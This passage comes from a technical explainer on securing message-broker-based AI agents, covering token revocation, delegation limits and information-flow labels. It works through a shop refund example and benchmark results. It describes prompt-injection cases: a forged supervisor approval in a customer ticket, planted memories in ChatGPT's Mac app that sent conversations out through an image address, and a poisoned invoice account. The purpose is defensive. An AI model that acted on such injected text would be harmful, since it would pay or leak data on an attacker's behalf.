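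A limit on the number of uses can be safer than a limit on time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares a token to the copy of a value in a processor's cache, which can become outdated when the original changes. If an agent acts *v* times a minute and its token lasts *T* minutes, it can take up to *v* × *T* actions after its permission is revoked. An agent that makes 30 refunds a minute with a ten-minute token could therefore make up to 300. If it has to renew its permission after every five refunds, it can make at most five after the permission is revoked, however fast it works. A token for a single refund has the tightest such limit, so the shop could let it wait longer in the queue.

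### Revoking a permission that is already in the queue

An issuer cannot take a token back, because the holder may have copies, so revoking it means telling whoever checks it that it is no longer valid. If a receiver can check a token entirely offline, revocation becomes "extremely hard or even impossible", according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026). One of the paper's remedies is to let tokens expire after about five minutes and make agents request new ones, but this brings back the problem of tokens expiring while messages wait in the queue.

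An issuer can also publish a list of revoked tokens. An attacker who blocks delivery of a new list can keep a revoked token working, so Pesonen recommends lists that expire. A verifier without a current list must then treat every token that depends on the list as invalid. After a night offline, an agent that checks tokens itself would have to get the new list before acting on anything in its queue. If only the payment tool checks tokens, the agent doesn't need the list.

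In publish-subscribe, a new subscriber normally receives only future messages and cannot ask a publisher for the current list. Pesonen sketched a system in which subscribing also requests the latest list, and brokers keep a copy so they can reply. MQTT's retained messages could do much the same job.

Stopping an agent and revoking its token may not prevent a payment. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a task reserves something with an outside provider and puts a message in a queue. The operator cancels the task, revokes its token and sees its process exit, but the message is still in the queue. Another worker then takes the message and completes the reservation.

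Zhu and Wang propose a fence at every tool, a rule that rejects any action depending on the withdrawn permission. The operator must also account for every message in transit before declaring the permission fully withdrawn. If evidence is missing, the result counts as "indeterminate", not as success. In scripted tests without real providers, the late action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the permission at its source. It was blocked in two runs that also had a fence.

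Shutting down the worker could also interrupt valid tasks from someone else. In Zhu and Wang's design, a task can continue if it has a separate permission that is still valid, but the software must recheck that permission and record the switch.

No fence can undo a completed payment or recall information that an agent has already received.

### Three ways to combine tokens with a broker

The broker could exchange tokens at delivery. The triage agent would bind its token to the broker, the only recipient it can identify. When the broker delivers the request, it would replace that token with one bound to the receiving agent, and the ten minutes would start then. An ordinary MQTT broker does not inspect payloads, so the shop would need an extension or a separate trusted program. Anyone who took over that program could use every permission waiting in the queue.

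Alternatively, the message could carry no permission, and the refund agent would have to claim the task from a permission service before working on it. The service would check the agent's identity, mark the task as taken and return a token bound to that agent. If the service checks that the task is unclaimed and marks it as taken in one step, only one copy of the agent can get the token. Claims also need to expire so that another copy can take over if an agent crashes. The crashed agent may already have issued the refund, so the payment tool must still enforce one refund per order.

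The shop could also keep the permission at the payment gate. The triage agent would store a record there allowing refund agents to pay up to $50 on order 1042, then publish the request with only a reference number. The gate would look up the record when the refund agent proposed the payment. *AI Identity* describes a similar arrangement called a token vault. The agent holds a reference, and the vault either makes the outside call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. Permission can then be revoked by invalidating the reference. Other subscribers could read the number in the message, so the gate must also check who is calling.

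Each method gives up some of the decoupling that the broker provided:

| Method | Space | Time | Synchronisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker exchanges tokens | the agents need not know each other, but the broker must know who may receive refund permissions | kept, if the broker's token outlasts the queue | kept for both agents |
| Agent claims the task | the permission service must know the agents | requests can wait, but the service must be running when work starts | the refund agent waits for an answer |
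| Gate looks up the permission | the triage agent must know which gate will check the payment | requests can wait, but the gate must be running when the triage agent publishes | the triage agent waits until the gate has stored the record |

The lookup suits the shop best. The gate already looks up supervisors' approvals, and it has to be running for any payment to happen. Since the shop can delete a record at any time, it can let permissions stay valid while messages wait in a queue overnight. Tokens are more useful when the tools belong to another company that cannot, or should not, read the shop's records.

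### How far a compromised agent can reach

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes and asks what the agent can still do. It examines three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorisation rules. It considers four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent (an agent to which another has delegated part of its task).

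By default, the three frameworks prevented none of these. MCP partly prevented the use of stolen tokens, because each token works with only one server, but it had no way to narrow permissions from one agent to the next. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph by running it with a scripted agent in place of a model, but for the others they only read the code or the specification. Their two tables are inconsistent about whether MCP supports key rotation, revocation and audit records. The frameworks do not claim to be authorisation systems, so the comparison mainly shows how much they leave to developers.

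The researchers then built a prototype of about 160 lines of Python that issues tokens and checks every tool call. They call it a broker, but it doesn't carry messages between agents. When one agent delegates a sub-task to another, the prototype issues a short-lived token that covers only that sub-task and is bound to the receiving agent. The prototype rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on one unrestricted bearer token.

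The environment was synthetic, so the size of this difference is weak evidence about real systems. The researchers chose the total of 8,100 actions, and 1.5 is the average number that the scenarios delegated. With twice as many tools, the total would double but the average would stay the same. Dantuluri and Sundi stress that the useful finding is that the agent's reach depends on its task and not on the size of the system.

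Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, far less than a model call takes. A check on another machine would also need a network round trip. The tests did not include a live model, so they didn't measure how often narrow tokens would stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. Dantuluri and Sundi work at VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

The paper reports that the prototype blocks the confused deputy, but the prototype blocks only actions outside the grant. The paper's definition of a confused deputy also includes an agent that uses legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose. For example, if the refund agent has a valid token for $50 on order 1042 and a customer lies about the damage, the prototype would allow the payment.

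The prototype also issues each token to a particular agent, so the delegating agent must know which agent will do the work. To use the prototype with a topic, the shop would still need one of the three methods above.

### Outdated permissions without an attacker

Tallam expects several questions to remain even without prompt injection, including how much of a person's authority each agent inherits, whether that authority is still valid when the agent acts, and whether an agent may combine information from sources that it may read separately. In the shop, a supervisor could approve a refund at 11:50 and withdraw the approval at noon. If the request waits in the queue until 12:05, an uncompromised refund agent with an old token will still pay the refund.

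Tallam describes three such failures in a business AI platform, none involving an attacker. In the first, a login component was supposed to restrict each session to one workspace, but when the restriction failed, it fell back to a general login that gave users access beyond that workspace. In the second, the software reported that a user had entered a restricted workspace although the restriction had not taken effect. In the third, agent components could present valid credentials although nobody had verified how their software was built. Engineers fixed the first two by making the request fail whenever the restriction failed. Three cases from one platform don't show how common such failures are, but better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented any of them.

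A system can check permissions when a task starts, at each access, or before it returns the result. Checking only at the start misses permissions withdrawn later. Checking at each access catches these withdrawals but can stop a task halfway, and checking at the end may waste work already done. Tallam regards the choice as a policy decision that depends on how much risk an organisation accepts.

*Agent Transfer Protocol* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents ATP, a protocol that connects agents in different organisations. It works much like email, with each organisation's server keeping an inbox for its agents. A subscription lasts one hour by default, and the subscriber can renew it. The publisher's server checks that the subscription is still valid when an event arrives and again before each delivery, so it does not send events that are still waiting when the subscription expires.

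The receiving server makes these checks only before it stores a message. It rejects messages from another organisation that are more than five minutes old, but doesn't check the age of stored messages. In tests, agents collected messages after being offline for six and ten minutes. If a courier's agent was subscribed to the shop's orders until 11:00, and an order arrived at 10:59, the agent could still read that order hours later, for as long as the courier's server kept it.

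Qiu and colleagues leave delegation and permission for business actions to other mechanisms, so a short-lived refund token in a stored message could still expire before the agent reads it.

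## Tracking where information came from and where it may go

A token that authorizes one refund limits what the refund agent can pay, but once the agent has read a customer's address, neither the token nor the payment gate stops it from repeating the address in a reply. Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the data instead. Each item has a label that records who may read it and how far to trust it, and software outside the model copies the label onto everything an agent produces after reading the item.

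### Secrecy labels and trust labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) uses two labels. The secrecy label is the set of people or programs that may read an item. The trust label, in its simplest form, is "untrusted" if an outsider could have influenced the item and "trusted" otherwise.

Suppose Ben placed order 1042 and Ana placed order 1043. Staff and Ben may read Ben's record, and staff and Ana may read Ana's. A text that draws on both records may go only to staff, because nobody else appears in both sets. In general, if an agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, and *R*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*, then

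*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*),

and *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are. Mixing data can therefore make a label stricter but never looser.

Before each tool call, the software checks two rules:

1. **Secrecy.** An agent may send data to a group of recipients only if every one of them is a permitted reader.
2. **Trust.** An agent may take a sensitive action only if the decision to take it, and the arguments of the call, come from trusted data alone.

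An operator can relax the second rule for particular arguments. A tool that sends messages might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text. For tools that send data out, the operator can also allow calls that satisfy either rule. A supervisor could then tell the agent to give an address to a new courier who is not on the label, if nothing untrusted influenced the decision.

### Why nobody has to read the agent's code

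The software that assigns these labels treats the agent as a black box. The agent's output can depend only on what it has read, so the combined label of everything it has read is strict enough for any output. This holds whether the agent is a ten-line program, a language model, or a language model that an attacker controls.

Worst-case reach includes what an agent could learn indirectly through other agents. It rests on the same assumption, but an operator calculates it in advance from permissions, whereas labels depend on what each agent has actually read. With labels, an agent that is permitted to read 500 orders but has so far read only Ben's can still write to Ben.

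Tracking that ignores the code is imprecise. If the agent reads Ana's record and then writes "Thank you for your message", the reply inherits the restriction on her record even though it reveals nothing about her. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* names this as a research challenge, because a language model mixes all its inputs and nobody can reliably tell which of them shaped a given sentence. According to the paper, an operator has to trust the labels, the software that copies them, and the software that enforces the rules, instead of trusting the model.

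### DEFCON: event processing without trusted subscribers

Some event systems were designed for untrusted subscribers well before language models became subscribers. Migliavacca, Papagiannis and colleagues built *DEFCON* (2010) for competing traders who share one machine near a stock exchange. Each trader contributes programs, called processing units, that receive and publish events. These units may contain bugs or leak information on purpose. The paper argues that access lists cannot protect traders from such units, because any unit allowed to read orders can also leak them.

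DEFCON trusts the operating system, the Java runtime and its own platform. It also assumes that only accountable parties can install units, and it does not cover attacks that use timing or exhaust the machine's resources.

Each part of an event has its own label. In a bid, for example, every unit may read the event's type, only units cleared for the private market may read the price, and reading the trader's identity requires a further clearance. Secrecy tags are "sticky", so a unit that combines data from two clients produces data with both clients' tags. Integrity tags, which certify the source of data, are "fragile", so if a unit mixes stock prices with a client's data, the result loses the exchange's tag. Only a unit with an explicit privilege can remove a secrecy tag or add an integrity tag.

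DEFCON keeps one label for a unit's whole memory instead of tracking each variable in its code. A unit must ask to raise its label before it reads a secret part of a message. If the system raised labels automatically, a unit could leak a secret by no longer sending public messages. In an example from the slides by Migliavacca and colleagues, one unit publishes a secret part only if a stock's name begins with a certain letter. A second unit looks for that part. If the part exists, the second unit's label rises automatically and it can no longer send public messages, so an observer who sees the messages stop learns the letter. DEFCON therefore answers "not found" to a unit without clearance, whether or not the part exists. Publishers also receive no information about who got their messages, so space decoupling helps to keep secrets here.

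Labels can't track information that units exchange in other ways. DEFCON's units run inside one Java process for speed, and Java's standard libraries contain about 4,000 shared variables and more than 2,000 built-in functions through which units might exchange data. The researchers wrote tools that removed the variables and functions no unit needed, declared others safe, and blocked or duplicated most of the rest. The researchers had to inspect 52 by hand, which took four days. This work requires each unit's compiled code to find hidden channels, but it doesn't involve predicting how the unit responds to messages.

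Labels and isolation together reduced the number of events processed per second by a median of 20%, with a delay of about 2 milliseconds per trade. Isolation caused nearly all of that reduction. Label checks added about half a millisecond to the delay, and isolation added about one millisecond. Running each trader in a separate process instead led to delays of around 8 milliseconds. An agent already runs in its own process and may wait seconds for its model, so label checks would add very little to its total delay.

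### The refund request, message by message

The shop can apply the same method to its agents. The software around each agent keeps a label for the agent's context, updates it whenever the model reads something, and attaches it to every message the agent publishes. The broker only has to carry the label, and MQTT 5.0 messages have room for it alongside the payload. Topic permissions still matter, because a program that could publish a message with a false "trusted" label would defeat the scheme.

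The agents' standing instructions are trusted, and anyone may read them. Suppose Ben submits the false ticket about order 1042, and the refund agent reads only that order's record, without the delivery note:

| Item | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's ticket | staff, Ben | untrusted |
| Triage agent's request, "refund $180, approved by supervisor" | staff, Ben | untrusted |
| Record of order 1042 | staff, Ben | trusted |
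| Refund agent's context after reading both | staff, Ben | untrusted |
| Proposed refund of $180 | staff, Ben | untrusted |

A signature would show that the triage agent wrote the request, but the label also shows that it derives from a stranger's text. Rewording the ticket in the shop's own format does not remove the label. The refund call breaks the trust rule, so the software refuses it or holds it for a clerk, who can see that the supervisor's approval came from an untrusted source.

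An honest complaint would get the same labels, so the trust rule on its own, like SEAgent's rule about unverified senders, stops every refund that starts with a customer's ticket.

The secrecy rule is more selective. Suppose Ben asks for the delivery address of Ana's order 1043, and the agent looks it up. The agent's context now combines data that staff and Ben may read with data that staff and Ana may read, so only staff may read what the agent writes. The software blocks the reply to Ben, even if the model has translated the address or spelled it backwards. If Ben had asked about his own order, the reply would go through.

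For this to work, the shop needs a separate reply topic for each customer, which only that customer and the staff have permission to read. All customers can see `shop/replies/out`, so no customer's data may go there.

### What happens on a busy topic

The worked example left out the wildcard subscription, which may deliver hundreds of retained records to the refund agent as soon as it connects. Once the agent has received two orders from different customers, only staff may read anything it writes, so it can't answer a customer. Once it has received a delivery note, its context is untrusted, so it can't pay a refund. Both restrictions can apply before the agent handles its first ticket.

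This build-up happens even if most messages are harmless. Suppose one record in a hundred, at random, contains a customer's note. The chance that an agent's context is still trusted after *n* records is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 records and less than 1% after 500. The agent cannot clear the label by summarising its context, because the summary inherits the label of the records it is based on.

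Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure the effect of adding labels and the two kinds of rule to an ordinary agent. Without attacks, the agent's completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted values from the model

The same paper presents FIDES, an agent design that delays the build-up by keeping untrusted text out of the model's context. When a tool returns data, FIDES does the following:

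1. It compares the label of each field with the current label of the context.
2. If showing the field would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the value in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Otherwise, the model sees the value.
3. The model can use the name as an argument in a tool call, for example to forward a complaint to a clerk without reading it.
4. Before running the tool, FIDES replaces the name with the stored value and its label, then checks the rules.

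The decision to forward the complaint stays trusted because the complaint did not influence it, but the complaint's text stays untrusted. An operator can allow this combination for a tool that only delivers text to staff.

When the model needs a variable's contents, it can open the variable, which gives the context the variable's label. It can also send a question about the variable to a second model that has no tools, as in the dual-LLM pattern, and store the answer in a new variable. A hostile email could still manipulate the second model, for example by making it return an empty summary, but the email's text would not reach the model that chooses the actions.

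Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o, averaging five runs:

| Agent | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, rules off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

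The percentages are for tasks completed without an attack, and the attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged. The rules brought the attacks to zero. Hiding text in variables wasn't enough, because with the rules off the model could still open a variable and obey the text inside. The hiding did help the agent complete more tasks. With the rules enforced, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. GPT-4o and o1 are both old now, and much of FIDES's remaining loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making needless calls, which a current model would probably do less often.

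The zero results depend on correct labels, and here the labels could hardly be wrong because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An organization would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

The paper also separates tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent finds. Forwarding three emails requires the same tool calls whatever the emails contain, but the calls needed to follow the instructions in a file depend on those instructions. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks were of the second kind, compared with only 5% of the office tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended, because it is hard to distinguish an attack from a task that tells an agent to read an untrusted file and make the payments it describes. Deciding on a refund also depends on what the complaint says, so the shop's figures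 would be closer to those for banking than to those for office tasks.

For such cases, FIDES can limit the second model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, and record that form in the label. The operator can then let an untrusted answer influence a sensitive action if the answer is short enough. A yes or no carries one bit, which leaves no room for instructions. The experiments did not use this feature.

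### Asking a person about the data instead of each action

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons undervalue labels. Many real agents ask a person before every sensitive action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when a call would break a rule. The researchers therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks.

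The agent PRUDENTIA adds three things to FIDES. It gives the model the labels and each tool's rule, so the model can plan around them. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and which calls will follow. It can also request that a person endorse the data, which changes the label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals.

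On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that asked for approval before every sensitive action completed 24.3% of tasks without human involvement. The share was 35.5% with labels and rules, 50.1% with FIDES and 59.1% with PRUDENTIA. With o4-mini, FIDES completed slightly more tasks than PRUDENTIA (75.7% against 73.2%), but it required about 37 approvals across all its completed tasks, compared with about 19 for PRUDENTIA.

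Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. However, the tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, which the agent could do without reading anything a stranger had written. A refund agent has to read such text to do its job.

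No people took part in these tests, so the researchers assumed that a person would approve the right calls and stop the hostile ones. A person has more to judge when endorsing a ticket than when approving a single payment. If a clerk endorses Ben's ticket, every sentence in it becomes trusted, including the one about the supervisor, and may then influence any tool the agent has. If the ticket leads to only one payment, endorsing it doesn't save the clerk a decision. PRUDENTIA deliberately has no equivalent for secrecy. Whether an agent may disclose something depends heavily on the situation, so Kolluri and colleagues preferred to have a person asked about each call.

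### Agents that remember

A long-running subscriber keeps notes, summaries and earlier results, and hostile text stored in any of them can affect what it does later. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's stored memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. The app treated its memories as the user's own preferences, even though they included the attacker's text.

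*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives stored results permanent labels. In the paper's example, an agent retrieves an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account on Monday. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Even if the agent ignores any instructions in the invoice, it may pay the attacker's account.

SPA's model receives the user's request, the available tools and a description of each stored result, such as "details of the Acme invoice", but never the stored invoice itself. It uses these to write a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if any step would break a rule. If the plan passes, an ordinary program carries it out exactly, and the model cannot revise it. Results are stored with their labels, so a bank account that was untrusted on Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday. With labels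 of this kind, the delivery note that a customer wrote in March would still be untrusted when the refund agent received it in June.

SPA also labels decisions. If a plan contains the step "if the complaint mentions damage, pay a refund", the payment inherits the complaint's label even though the call contains none of the complaint's text.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, a version that they made by splitting each task into two to five requests:

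| Benchmark | Label checks | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Planning before reading had already stopped nearly all these attacks, so the label checks had little left to prevent, and they reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Two of the remaining successful attacks on AgentDojo-MQ were runs in which the checker had rejected the plan. The benchmark also hardly tests attacks that are stored in memory and take effect later. When the researchers let the model read stored values directly, with the label checks off, the attack success rate only rose from 0.3% to 0.6%. The results are therefore better evidence of how much strict labels reduce task completion than of how much they benefit a long-running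 agent. Hiding stored values did little harm by itself. With label checks on, later requests retrieved an earlier result in 89.9% of the cases in which one was available.

SPA assumes that each task starts with a trusted user's request. The shop's tasks start with a stranger's ticket, so staff would have to write a standing request, such as "handle the next ticket", and the ticket would count as data. SPA's checker would then reject any plan that pays a refund because of what the ticket says. A short answer from a second model would not help, because SPA gives the answer the full label of the text it came from. Girrens and Wang leave controlled ways of raising trust to future work.

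Agents also store information in files. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tracks labels through terminal commands. It records which files a command opens and which servers it contacts, combines their labels, and attaches the result to everything the command writes, without inspecting what the command does in between. It holds back file changes until it has checked them and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave, because nobody can recall data that a server has received.

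A sandbox is a restricted environment for running commands. In tests, the most permissive sandbox required 5.8 times as many approvals per completed task as FLOWSH on office-style work and 22.5 times as many on programming and system tasks. FLOWSH's completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. None of the 19 attacks succeeded when nobody was available to give approvals, even though the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output after the injection.

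FLOWSH has a problem similar to the busy topic's, because it gives all data from one server the same label. A company's own code and strangers' comments on GitHub, for example, get the same label.

### Keeping labels usable

The shop has three main ways to keep its refund agent useful under these rules, and each moves trust to a different component:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What the shop must trust |
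|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for each ticket | labels from earlier tickets building up | the software that clears the agent's context, notes and files |
| Separate topics for each label | one message tainting an agent that handles other kinds | whoever sorts messages into topics |
| Approved release | a strict label blocking every useful action | the person, program or model that approves the exception |

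Starting each ticket with a fresh context solves the secrecy half of the problem. If the agent reads only the order in question, its label is "staff, Ben", and it can answer Ben. It still cannot pay, because Ben's own ticket is untrusted. The wildcard subscription must also be removed, or the first retained messages will bring data from other tickets into the new context. The agent also loses what it could have learned from earlier tickets, such as that Ben has reported five broken vases this month. A fixed program could count Ben's claims and give the agent the number.

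Separate topics work well when there are few labels. The shop could put supervisors' requests on one topic and customers' tickets on another, with a separate agent for each. The first agent could then pay refunds without asking anyone, as long as it never read a ticket. Separating customers from one another this way would take 500 topics and 500 contexts. DEFCON avoids some of this by labelling the parts of an event separately. An agent can then receive an order's price without the customer's note, but an ordinary MQTT broker cannot split a message this way.

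To pay refunds based only on a customer's claim, the shop needs an approved release, which is a defined exception that allows untrusted data to influence a payment or secret data to leave the system. The payment gate can serve as an approved release if it accepts proposals from untrusted contexts, because staff can read every condition in its code. The gate's limits stay the same, so a false claim for $50 still succeeds.

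If a model decides what to release, the guarantee is stronger the less the model can output. Even short answers can together reveal a secret. A 30-character address takes 240 bits at eight bits per character, so an attacker who gets truthful yes-or-no answers to 240 well-chosen questions can reconstruct it. To keep the address secret, the shop would have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

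Researchers are also trying to make labels more precise. In one approach that Costa and colleagues describe, software looks for the few messages that influenced a model's answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can carry the combined label of those messages instead of a label for the whole context. This would help an agent that had read 500 orders but needed only one. It would not make Ben's refund trusted, because that answer depends on Ben's ticket.

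### What correct tracking cannot catch

Every guarantee here depends on the first label, which software often has to guess. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. People can also remove a label without noticing. If a supervisor pastes Ben's complaint into the comment field of the approvals program, the shop's software will treat Ben's words as the supervisor's. In their slides on DEFCON, Migliavacca and colleagues list correct labelling as a hard problem that needs better tools. If an operator marks a text as trusted because a scanner found no injection in it, the guarantee is only as reliable as the scanner.

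A record with a trusted label can still be false or out of date, and a model can still misread it. Suppose a supervisor writes "refund Ben's vase", but Ben has ordered two and the agent refunds the wrong one. Every input was trusted, so the call passes both rules. Kolluri and colleagues accept that labels cannot prevent such errors. An organisation may therefore still want people to approve some actions for reasons other than security.

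An agent's behaviour also reveals some information. FIDES tracks the data in a tool call but not what an observer could infer from the fact that the agent made the call. If the agent sends a complaint to a clerk only when another customer has reported the same courier, Ben may learn about that report from the delay. SPA's labels on decisions cover part of this problem, but neither design hides how long an agent takes to answer.
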